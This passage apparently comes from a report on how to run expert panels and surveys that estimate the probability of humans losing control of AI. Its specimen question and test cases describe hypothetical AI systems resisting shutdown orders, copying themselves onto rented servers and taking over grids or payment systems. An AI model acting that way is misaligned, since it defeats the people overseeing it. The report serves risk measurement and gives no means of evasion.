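Livermore eventually asked again and found out how much of the disagreement remained. This was better than dropping expert 5, because an outlier may be the only person on a panel who is right, and in a study of catastrophe the high answers contain most of the risk.

### SSHAC's levels and roles

The NRC, DOE and EPRI then paid for a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how such studies should be run. The committee (Budnitz and colleagues) declined to rule on which of the two was correct. It concluded that such studies disagree mostly because of their procedures and much less because of the earth science.

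They defined four levels of study. At the lowest, one analyst reviews the literature, much as in the previous section's review of published AI estimates. At the highest, a facilitator convenes a formal panel, and the study can cost more than a million dollars. They thought most technical issues don't warrant a panel. A panel on loss of control is probably warranted if a government will use the answer to decide whether to stop a training run, but probably not if a charity just wants a rough figure for planning.

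The most useful idea for AI in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) is to separate three roles. A *proponent* argues for one view. An *evaluator* weighs all the views, including any of their own. An *integrator* describes what the informed community as a whole believes. According to the paper, earlier studies confused these roles and sometimes had one person play several at once. Someone who has spent ten years arguing that AI will take over can present that case to the panel as a proponent. To sit on the panel as an evaluator, they must also be able to state the opposing case well enough that its supporters would accept the summary.

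The panel does not have to agree on the answer. In a SSHAC study, each expert first gives a personal judgement and then estimates how judgements are distributed across the whole informed community. One researcher who believes 1% and another who believes 50% can agree that their colleagues range from below 1% to above 50%, and roughly how many hold each view. Agreement on this distribution is much easier to reach, and Budnitz and colleagues consider it more useful to policymakers than the opinion of whichever five people were chosen for the panel.

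It also helps them deal with outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view a weight of one fifth. But if everyone, including the outlier, agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would say anything similar, the facilitator can justify a weight of one hundredth. Suppose four members of an AI panel give loss of control 2% and the fifth gives it 90%. The equally weighted average is 19.6%, but giving the fifth member a weight of one hundredth lowers it to 2.9%.

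This works less well for AI. Budnitz and colleagues call an expert an outlier only if the others also find no solid data or reasoning behind the view, and on loss of control each camp tends to think the other's view lacks that support. It is also unclear who belongs to the informed community. A view held by one in a hundred machine-learning researchers might be held by one in five people who work on AI safety. The organisers would have to define the community before seeing any answers, and they should expect complaints about any definition.

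Goossens and Cooke are sceptical of the long, structured discussion that SSHAC relies on, citing evidence that simple averages of separately collected judgements do better than methods based on interaction. They also want everyone with a stake in the result to commit beforehand to the rules for choosing experts and combining answers, because people readily find fault with a method once they dislike its result. But Budnitz and colleagues count inflexible formulas fixed in advance among the failings of earlier studies. For AI, where suspicion is high and billions of dollars depend on regulation, it seems safer to fix the rules in advance, including the rule for handling outliers.

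The NRC still uses the approach. Its *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) sets out three workshops, covering the data, the competing interpretations and feedback, with a peer-review panel taking part throughout.

### Delphi and IDEA

Most AI studies use something lighter. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s, replaces meetings with questionnaires. In the version that Simola and colleagues describe:

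1. The organisers send every expert the same questionnaire.
2. The experts answer independently and anonymously.
3. The organisers analyse the answers, leaving out the highest quarter and the lowest quarter.
4. They send the results back, and the experts may revise their answers.
5. They repeat this until the experts reach some degree of consensus.

Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation alone. But the third and fifth steps are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. If eight experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the mean is about 14%. Dropping the top two and bottom two answers lowers it to under 5%. Continuing until people agree also rewards those who give in. Simola and colleagues list other complaints, including that organisers can steer the answers between rounds and that ambiguous questions distort the results. Some organisers asked experts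 to rate their own expertise and kept only answers from those who rated themselves highly. But the ratings did not match objective expertise, and women consistently rated themselves lower than men did.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, with reasons.
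2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The experts compare evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. They do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set mathematically, often as a plain average (a later section compares the formulas).

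IDEA gets some of the benefit of SSHAC's discussions while keeping the final judgement private. Suppose one panel member gives 30% because she is counting any rogue system that takes a company a month to shut down, while the rest are counting only permanent loss of control. Half an hour of discussion will reveal this, and in the second round she might say 6%. A single-round survey would have reported a disagreement about risk where there was mostly a disagreement about words. (The next section deals with wording the questions.)

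Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA inside a larger calculation that resembles WASH-1400. They choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. Then they pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how much AI at a given score changes each part, and combine the estimates by simulation. For a cyberattack, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage. Each expert gives a range as well as a most likely value, and the simulation carries those ranges through to the final figure, which in principle avoids the worst fault of WASH-1400.

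Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, and it may not transfer easily. Experts can estimate how much AI increases cybercrime from its known level before AI, but loss of control has no such baseline because the risk without AI is zero. Jackson and colleagues raise a broader problem. The nuclear methods assume engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended settings. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators where experts are scarce, but models trained on the same published arguments would probably add little independent information.

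### 272 experts on 24 risks

The largest recent Delphi study on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts answered questions over three rounds in late 2025. In each round the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw other people's responses, and could revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, they divided probability among five levels of severity over the five years to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

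They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. The panel's mean probability of catastrophe in this scenario was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the five most severe risks, dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

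These figures are easy to misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so 21.5% is not the probability of losing control. The 24 figures can't be added up because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a bioweapon could count under at least two of them. The estimates are also conditional on their scenarios, so neither scenario gives an all-things-considered estimate.

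Saeri and colleagues caution in a footnote that their figures are means of subjective probabilities, given for a particular severity scale, period and scenario, and that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The scale looks fragile because, as the paper summarises it, "severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no obvious place.

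The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, could mislead people too. It shows how precisely the study measured the panel's mean, and experts can disagree much more widely than that. If 100 people had rated that risk, an interval of this width would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so many of their answers would be close to zero and some would be above 50%.

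The choice of panel and summary statistic probably affects these estimates a great deal. For LEAP's smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage), the median expert's estimate was roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel's mean for a single category of risk was higher, even though its deadline was slightly earlier and its threshold for deaths was much higher. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median, and the Delphi's definition of catastrophe includes political and social harms that LEAP's leaves out. The panels were also made up of different people, and neither result shows which group was better informed.

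### Experts who work for AI companies

A panel on loss of control should include employees of AI companies, because they see models months before release and know which safeguards staff actually use. But this inside knowledge also makes them a poor fit for an equally weighted average. Budnitz and colleagues justify equal weights only where experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Three colleagues who have read the same internal memo provide something closer to one independent opinion than to three.

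They also chose their jobs, and that choice can skew a panel's average. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 20% and 900 put it at 1%, for an average of 2.9%. Half of the worried researchers go into safety work, and so do 5% of the others. The safety teams then contain 50 worried people and 45 others, and their average is 11%, even though nobody has exaggerated or learned anything by joining. Selection can also lower the average, because people who come to think the work intolerably dangerous may resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September. A panel of current staff would then miss some of the most worried people.

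Many employees of AI companies hold shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to play down risks that might bring regulation. But talk of extreme danger also makes a company's product sound powerful, and a safety team may get a larger budget if its managers are frightened. The direction of the bias is hard to determine for any one person, so applying a fixed discount to employees' estimates can't correct for it.

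Fear may also discourage experts from joining a panel or speaking openly on it. Suppose an AI company says it dismissed a safety researcher for leaking sensitive information, while the researcher says the real reason was talking openly about risk. Colleagues considering joining a panel will have heard both accounts.

An outsider can't settle whether the company or the researcher is right, but a panel organiser doesn't need to, because in both cases some staff will decline to take part and others will give a safe answer. Even if the company's account is correct, an employee might wonder which details count as sensitive when explaining a probability to strangers, and the danger is plainer if the researcher's account is correct.

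### Anonymity, declared interests and a mixed panel

Organisers have to manage experts' interests, because looking for disinterested experts is futile. Goossens and Cooke observe that experts "have jobs, mortgages and professional reputations", and that they would still disagree even without those interests.

Anonymity eases panel members' fears, but it conflicts with the principle that outsiders should be able to check who said what. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of members and, separately, every answer under a code, with an independent body holding the key. Livermore's numbering worked a little like this, since outsiders could see that "expert 5" largely determined the mean and could recalculate it without him. Codes protect people less well on a small panel, where colleagues may recognise a favourite argument, and they don't help anyone whose employer objects to any contact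 with the panel. The organisers should therefore get each company's written permission for its staff to take part, and say publicly which companies refused.

Panel members should also declare their employer, shareholdings, funding and past public estimates. Saeri and colleagues state that their core team has no competing interests and that some of the panelists may hold positions in organisations with a stake in AI. Such declarations show readers where bias might enter, but not how large it is. Reporting the answers of company staff, former staff and everyone else separately would help more, provided each group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

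A mixed panel prevents any one employer or school of thought from dominating. A panel of twelve might have three current employees of different AI companies, two former employees, three machine-learning researchers from outside the safety field, two specialists in computer security or critical infrastructure, and two forecasters with good track records. A later section discusses giving more weight to people who do well on test questions. But whoever chooses the mix also influences the result. If safety staff average 15% and outsiders average 1%, a panel split evenly between them averages 8%, while one with three safety staff for every seven outsiders averages 5.2%. Readers should therefore see each group's average as well as the panel's.

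Company staff could also take part as what SSHAC calls *resource experts*, who supply data without arguing for a conclusion. They would describe what unreleased models can do, and other people would estimate the probabilities. This would narrow the gap in knowledge without requiring employees to give estimates themselves. However, it depends on their employers letting them speak frankly, and the panel would lose the judgement of people who have worked closely with the systems.

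If the organisers publish the experts' reasons, readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it. A fluent writer may still be wrong, though, and company staff may be unable to publish their best evidence. If an expert's whole explanation is "internal results that I can't describe", the organisers should publish that and give the combined figure both with and without that person's answer.

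## Asking for a probability in each year

A round of discussion catches some misunderstandings between panel members, but it is easier to prevent them by writing down what counts as loss of control, the date by which it would have to happen, and who decides whether it has happened.

### A specimen question

For a panel that meets in December 2026, a question on loss of control might read like this:

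> *Event.* One or more AI systems act against the direction of everyone entitled to control them, and people permanently lose the ability to stop or redirect them. *Threshold.* The systems control something that at least 10 million people depend on, such as an electricity grid, a payment system or an army, or no government is left that could try to stop them. A loss counts as permanent after twelve months, unless the deciders see a realistic prospect of ending it. Nobody has to die. *Signs.* Any one of these is enough to open a case, but not to prove it. (a) AI systems keep running for 30 days after their developer and a national government order a shutdown. (b) A government cannot use its own grid, payment system or army without an AI system's cooperation. (c) AI systems, with no human authority behind them, freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people or restrict the movement of 3%. *Exclusions.*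 Do not count AI systems that a person or group directs, or systems that people could still switch off but choose to keep. *Dates.* The period starts at 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027. Give the probability that people lose control by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031. Count the event from the day people lose control, even if confirming it takes another year. *Condition.* Answer twice. First allow for everything that might happen, including slowdowns and new laws. Then assume that, up to the date in question, no law, treaty or agreement between companies delays the training, release or use of any AI model by more than 30 days. *Disputes.* Five deciders, named in advance, rule by majority on whether the event more likely than not happened. They come from at least three countries, and none of them works for an AI company or sits on the panel. They rule on each date thirteen months after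 it, meeting in person and using printed evidence. If fewer than three can meet freely, there is no ruling. Estimate whether the event will happen, not whether the deciders will say that it did.

Nobody can observe permanence, so the twelve months serve as a proxy for it. Sign (c) adapts a question from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) about AI systems that freeze people's assets for more than a year or restrict their movement for three months. The specimen omits those minimum periods because the deciders should start looking early. The condition includes the word "use" because of LEAP's near miss in June, when a government restricted models that were already on the market.

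Organisers should try a draft on invented cases before any expert sees it:

| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto rented servers, and its developer spends four months and $50 million shutting down the copies | No. People regained control |
| Copies of an escaped model survive online for three years and commit petty fraud | No. They control nothing that millions of people depend on |
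| A general seizes power with AI systems that obey him | No. A person directs them |
| A government hands its payment system to an AI, parliament votes to take it back, and a year later the AI still refuses | Yes, unless there is a realistic way to end it |
| AI systems kill nearly everyone within a week | Yes, though perhaps nobody could rule on it |

The last case is hard to resolve. Forecasters have used panels to decide answers before, and *Long list of AI questions* leaves several of its questions to the best estimate of a "resolution council". But a council can't meet if its members are dead, and its ruling is unreliable if the AI controls what they read. In practice, the council would judge near misses and confirm that nothing had happened. The organisers also shouldn't pay prizes on this question, because someone who gave a high probability and was right would probably never collect,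 so forecasters who wanted to win would have a reason to answer low.

A conditional question needs to define its condition as carefully as its event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend conditional questions because an official learns little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change it. But the organisers then have to report exactly what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the figure was the chance that the rapid scenario would match reality best of those offered, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. The rapid scenario could be the best match without everything in it coming true, so the chance that all of it comes true could be well below 23%.

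### Four ways to get a curve

Suppose an expert gives loss of control a 4% chance by the end of 2027, 9% by the end of 2028 and 15% by the end of 2029. The organisers could get that curve out of her in four ways:

| Form | What the organisers ask | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | How likely is it by each date? | 4%, 9%, 15% |
| Fixed probabilities | When does the chance reach 5%? And 10%? | March 2028; March 2029 |
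| Yearly hazards | If people still have control when the year starts, how likely are they to lose it that year? | 4%, 5.2%, 6.6% |
| Total, then timing | How likely is it by the end of 2029? If it happens, in which year? | 15%; then 27%, 33%, 40% |

Real experts don't give the same curve each time, as a perfectly consistent expert would. The best evidence comes from surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when various milestones would become feasible. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They randomly gave each researcher either fixed dates or fixed probabilities throughout the survey.

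*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw medians for that milestone. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years answered 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those who were given fixed dates and asked for the probability answered 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The chance within 20 years was therefore either 50% or 30%, depending on the form of the question. After fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years in one group and 34 in the other. The forecasts are now out of date, but the gap appeared in all three surveys, and because respondents were randomly assigned a form of the question, the wording must have caused it.

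*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first of these surveys, found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate. Some later evidence favours fixed probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate in both forms. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and only 0.26 with fixed values, so fixed probabilities are better for identifying good forecasters. However, some people got confused and gave numbers that went down where they should have gone up.

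Asking experts for the date when the chance reaches a fixed level is a serious problem here because people may never lose control of AI, whereas an exchange rate always has some value. An expert who thinks the total chance is 4% cannot give a date for 10%. In Adamczewski's figures, when researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because some people wrote enormous numbers.

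Fixed dates don't have this problem, and they match the way Christiano and others already publish their estimates. The main weakness of fixed dates is that the organisers choose them, and an expert may take the choice as a hint about when the danger is.

Yearly hazards give a government the probabilities it needs at the start of each year, but they are surprisingly hard to estimate. To give a hazard for 2030, an expert has to imagine that people still have control when the year begins, and treat that as some evidence about how dangerous AI is. Errors also add up across years, so an expert who overstates each of five small hazards by one percentage point will overstate the probability for the whole period by nearly five points.

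Asking for a total probability and then the timing separates two questions that people often answer for different reasons. An expert may be quite sure that any takeover would come soon after AI research becomes fully automated, but have little idea whether one will happen. LEAP asked about its smaller AI disaster this way. Multiplying its medians gives 15.5% by 2031 (62% × 25%) and 31% by 2035 (62% × 50%).

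Those products may be some way from what the median expert would have said. Here are three invented experts whose medians match LEAP's:

| Expert | Happens by 2050 | If so, by 2031 | Own figure for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 62% | 10% | 6.2% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 6.2% |

The product of the medians is 15.5%, but multiplying each expert's two answers together and taking the median of those products gives 6.2%. If A had said 25% for the timing, B 50% and C 10%, the product of the medians would still be 15.5%, but the median of the individual products would be 22.5%. The organisers should therefore multiply each person's two answers together before combining them across people, and publish the results.

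Organisers of a panel on loss of control have good reason to start with fixed dates, using a slightly unusual layout. Each expert divides 100% among the five years and a sixth box, "not before 2032", while the screen shows the running totals.

 

In experiments for a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked people to give each one a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. This reduced their overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Asking experts to fill in every interval may also make them less influenced by numbers they have seen in the news. In an experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found that such anchors had less effect on those who described a whole distribution than on those who gave only a mean.

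On a separate page, each expert would then give a yearly hazard for 2029 and for 2031, as a check on the boxes (the next section explains how to test the answers for contradictions). Total-then-timing is useful for anything after 2031, where a separate figure for each year would be falsely precise. Finally, each expert should see their own curve and be able to change it. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys entered numbers and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to them. Adamczewski found one respondent who had given 90% for a date at which the fitted curve was at 99.98%.

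### Events, windows and answer boxes

The description of the event can matter even more than the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about machines that can do every task and others about machines that can do every occupation. The 50% point was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates should be close. The questions about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have contributed to the difference.

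They also tried three wordings of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each on a different random group. 47% of researchers gave a probability above 10% when the cause was "future AI advances", and 51% did when it was human inability to control advanced AI. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should have been no higher. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, the four-point gap could be chance, or naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine.

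The remaining group's question added "within the next 100 years". According to AI Impacts, 41% of this group gave a probability above 10%, only six points lower than the share with no deadline. People might judge how frightening an event is and hardly notice how long it has to happen. Or the researchers may have thought that nearly all of the danger lies within this century, which would be reasonable for anyone who expected machines to match humans by 2047.

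People who think about AI risk at length can distinguish between time periods. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, for a somewhat broader set of bad outcomes, the figures were 40% and 30%. Much of the two groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

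Organisers can test whether panel members neglect the length of the time window by first asking half of them about one year and the other half about five years. If both halves give about 5%, the members are probably neglecting it. Printing all the dates side by side afterwards should help, because the difference between 2027 and 2031 is hard to overlook when both are on the same line.

Preset answer ranges can also influence people's estimates. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues could enter any number. Five of the seven ranges are above 20%, which might suggest to an unsure person that a normal answer is above 20% too, and the middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip". The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range, while the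 researchers' median was 5%.

There isn't enough evidence to attribute much of that gap to the boxes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several other possible explanations: the audience chose to attend, AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey, and the Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Nobody gave the same audience both versions of the question, so the effect of the boxes is unknown.

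These ranges are too coarse for yearly probabilities. Christiano's 4% for one year would fall in the lowest range, along with one in a million. His 15% for three years would fall in the same range as 6%.

### Very small probabilities

Some experts will want to answer 0.1% or less for a single year, and the format of the question can affect answers that small more than anything else does. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When the team showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again, the median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

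The second answer has problems too, so it doesn't show that the 2% was meaningless. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it, and they may have meant only "very unlikely". Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the probability at about 15%. As of 2024 the team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers and would probably change their answers less.

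Any amount of attention to a remote possibility may bias estimates of its probability. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, from Karger's institute, notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them once prompted to think about them. Members of a panel on loss of control spend days thinking about it, so they may overweight its probability.

Three aids are available, and none is a cure.

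*Comparison with known risks.* A list of known risks has to suit the question. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put the yearly risk of death in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million for terrorism and 1 in 8 million for floods. Those are risks to one person, while loss of control would affect everybody at once, so a list full of such figures would lower experts' answers. Coin tosses are less likely to bias them. The chance of five heads in a row is about 3%, of seven 0.8%, of ten 0.1% and of thirteen 0.01%. An expert who wants to say 0.1% can ask herself whether losing control next year would surprise her as much as ten heads in a row.

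In the three studies of *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), showing people comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. But people gave very different answers on a "1 in x" scale and an "x in 100,000" scale, with or without the comparisons.

*A logarithmic scale.* On an ordinary ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, everything below 1% fits into the first millimetre. On a logarithmic line from 0.01% to 100%, each tenfold step takes up 2.5 centimetres, so experts can easily distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. But half of the line is now below 1%, and people who aim for the middle will land around 1%. It seems best to let experts type a number and to show it back to them as both a percentage and a frequency with a fixed denominator, such as "0.4%, or 40 in 10,000". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*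 (2023) recommends giving more than one format, because people tend to find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators.

*Decomposition into steps.* The expert splits the event into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. For loss of control by the end of 2029, she might give a 40% chance that AI capable of a takeover exists by then, a 25% chance that such an AI gets out of its developer's control, and a 30% chance that nobody can then stop it. The product is 3%. She has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. An average rogue AI might have a 10% chance of evading everyone who tries to stop it, but one that is capable of a takeover and has already escaped its developer's control would have a better chance. If she mistakenly used 10% instead of 30%, her answer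 would fall to 1%.

### Does multiplying bias the answer down?

The best-known decomposition in this field is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Critics suspected that the method had produced the low number, because people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability and the effect compounds over six premises. If the right figure for each premise is 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 80% each time gets 26%.

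*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concedes that the result may be too sensitive to the number of premises, and that the product is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He replied to the critics that refusing to split an argument up also introduces bias. A story with six necessary steps can sound convincing even when several of them are doubtful, and people may not notice this until they have to give each step a probability. He also restated the argument with fewer premises as a partial check.

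Both sides have a point, and a panel can protect itself with little effort. Three or four steps are usually enough. The expert should add a line for every route that the steps leave out, which might raise the 3% above to 4%. She should also give a direct estimate before she starts multiplying. If that estimate was 12%, three times the 4% she got from the steps, she should look for a step that is too low or a route she forgot, without assuming that either estimate is right.

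When multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives an extremely small number, the most likely mistake is in the argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability only holds if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose an expert multiplies her steps and gets one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that her reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The chance of faulty reasoning then contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times her calculated figure. Anyone who gives loss of control in 2027 a one in a million chance should be able to explain why their reasoning is reliable enough to support that number.

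### Conditional trees

Decomposition breaks the event into its parts, while a conditional tree maps earlier events that would change an expert's estimate of its probability. McCaslin and colleagues built such trees for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events in the coming years that were at least 10% likely and would shift their estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it did not.

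A good question needs both a large shift and a decent chance of happening. Karger gives a striking example from the project with the 22 forecasters. The sceptics, at 0.1%, said they would go up to 1% if an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That is a tenfold rise, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it did not happen, their estimate would fall from 0.1% to about 0.09%:

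0.1% = 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.09%.

So they expected to learn almost nothing from this question, although a "yes" would have shaken them.

McCaslin and colleagues found that, by this standard, their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison rests on eight people, most of them sceptical about AI risk, who made some of their forecasts very quickly. Even the best new question scored only 6.3% on a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be, and the best of the popular ones scored 0.3%.

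Karger's project was more discouraging, because even the best near-term question would close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the worried group and the sceptics. But that project concerned risk up to 2100. For a panel whose period ends in 2031, a good part of what would lead to a loss of control would happen in the next year or two, so events in those years ought to be more informative.

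The full method takes dozens of interviews, which few panels can manage. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and only one or two finished questions from each. A panel of twelve could end each interview by asking what the expert would have to see by the end of 2027 to double their figure for 2029, and what would halve it. One candidate, already in McCaslin and colleagues' set, is whether developers have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has started to seek power. This would not count as a loss of control under the specimen question if the developers succeeded, but most of the panel would probably want to change their numbers.

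## Checking that one person's numbers fit together

By the end of a session, each expert has given about a dozen numbers for the same event: a probability for each year, a couple of yearly hazards, some conditional answers and perhaps a product of several steps. Some of these numbers will probably be inconsistent with each other. The organisers should look for inconsistencies before they combine the experts' answers, while each expert still remembers what she meant.

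Four tests find most of the contradictions. The test on dates comes first because it needs only one row of answers. The others compare answers to different questions, so a failure may just mean that the expert misread a question.

| Test | Rule | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | A later date cannot have a lower cumulative probability | Loss of control: 15% by the end of 2028, 12% by the end of 2029 |
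| 2. Events | A narrower event cannot be likelier than a wider one that contains it | By the end of 2031: 6% that AI causes human extinction, 4% that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity |
| 3. Conditions | An overall probability must be at least the probability of a condition times the probability given that condition | By the end of 2028: 30% for superintelligence, 50% for loss of control if superintelligence exists, 5% for loss of control overall |
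| 4. Parts | The probabilities for the parts of a period must add up to the probability for the whole | 3% during 2027, 4% during 2028, 5% during 2029, but 9% for the three years together |

The test on events works only if the wider event contains the narrower one. Extinction caused by AI is not always a loss of control under the specimen question, which excludes AI systems that a person directs. So an expert who gives 4% to extinction by AI and 3% to loss of control has not necessarily contradicted herself.

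The test on conditions is easier to follow with 100 equally likely futures. If superintelligence exists by the end of 2028 in 30 of them, and people lose control in half of those, they lose control in at least 15. The other 70 futures can only add to that total, so the expert's overall figure could be anything from 15% to 85%, but not 5%. All three numbers must share a deadline, though. If her 50% meant that people would lose control eventually, 5% by the end of 2028 may be consistent with her other numbers.

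Organisers can't run this test on the specimen question unless they also ask experts how likely a world without long delays to AI is. Experts currently give only the probability of loss of control overall and its probability in that world. Suppose an expert says 5% overall and 20% without long delays. Her answers imply at most a 25% chance that there are no long delays, since 25% of 20% is already 5%. If she actually thinks that chance is 50%, she has contradicted herself.

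The test on parts is for interval probabilities only, since yearly hazards don't have to add up to the total.

An expert who divides 100% among six boxes can't fail the tests on dates or parts, but her percentages can still be inconsistent with the hazards she gives on a separate page. If she puts 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6 points on the years 2027 to 2031, 79 points are left at the start of 2031, and her hazard for that year should be about 7.6% (6 ÷ 79). If she wrote 3%, her answers conflict and she should recheck them.

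Small mismatches may come from rounding, so in one analysis in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) treated answers as coherent if they were within about one percentage point of a coherent set. That allowance is reasonable for somebody who gives a probability of 15%, but it would hide any contradiction between figures as small as 0.2% and 0.1%.

### Why coherence matters

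The best-known argument for coherence, from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, again treats a probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% sure that a statement is true and 51% sure that it is false. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses two cents either way. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

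The same thing happens to the expert who gave 15% for the end of 2028 and 12% for the end of 2029:

1. She pays 15 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if people lose control by the end of 2028.
2. She sells, for 12 cents, a ticket that is worth a dollar if they lose control by the end of 2029. She is now 3 cents down.
3. If people lose control by the end of 2028, both tickets pay. She collects a dollar and hands it over, and is still 3 cents down.
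4. If they lose control during 2029, only the ticket she sold pays, and she is $1.03 down.
5. If they still have control at the end of 2029, neither ticket pays, and she is 3 cents down.

She may never place these bets, but she called both prices fair, and they can't both be.

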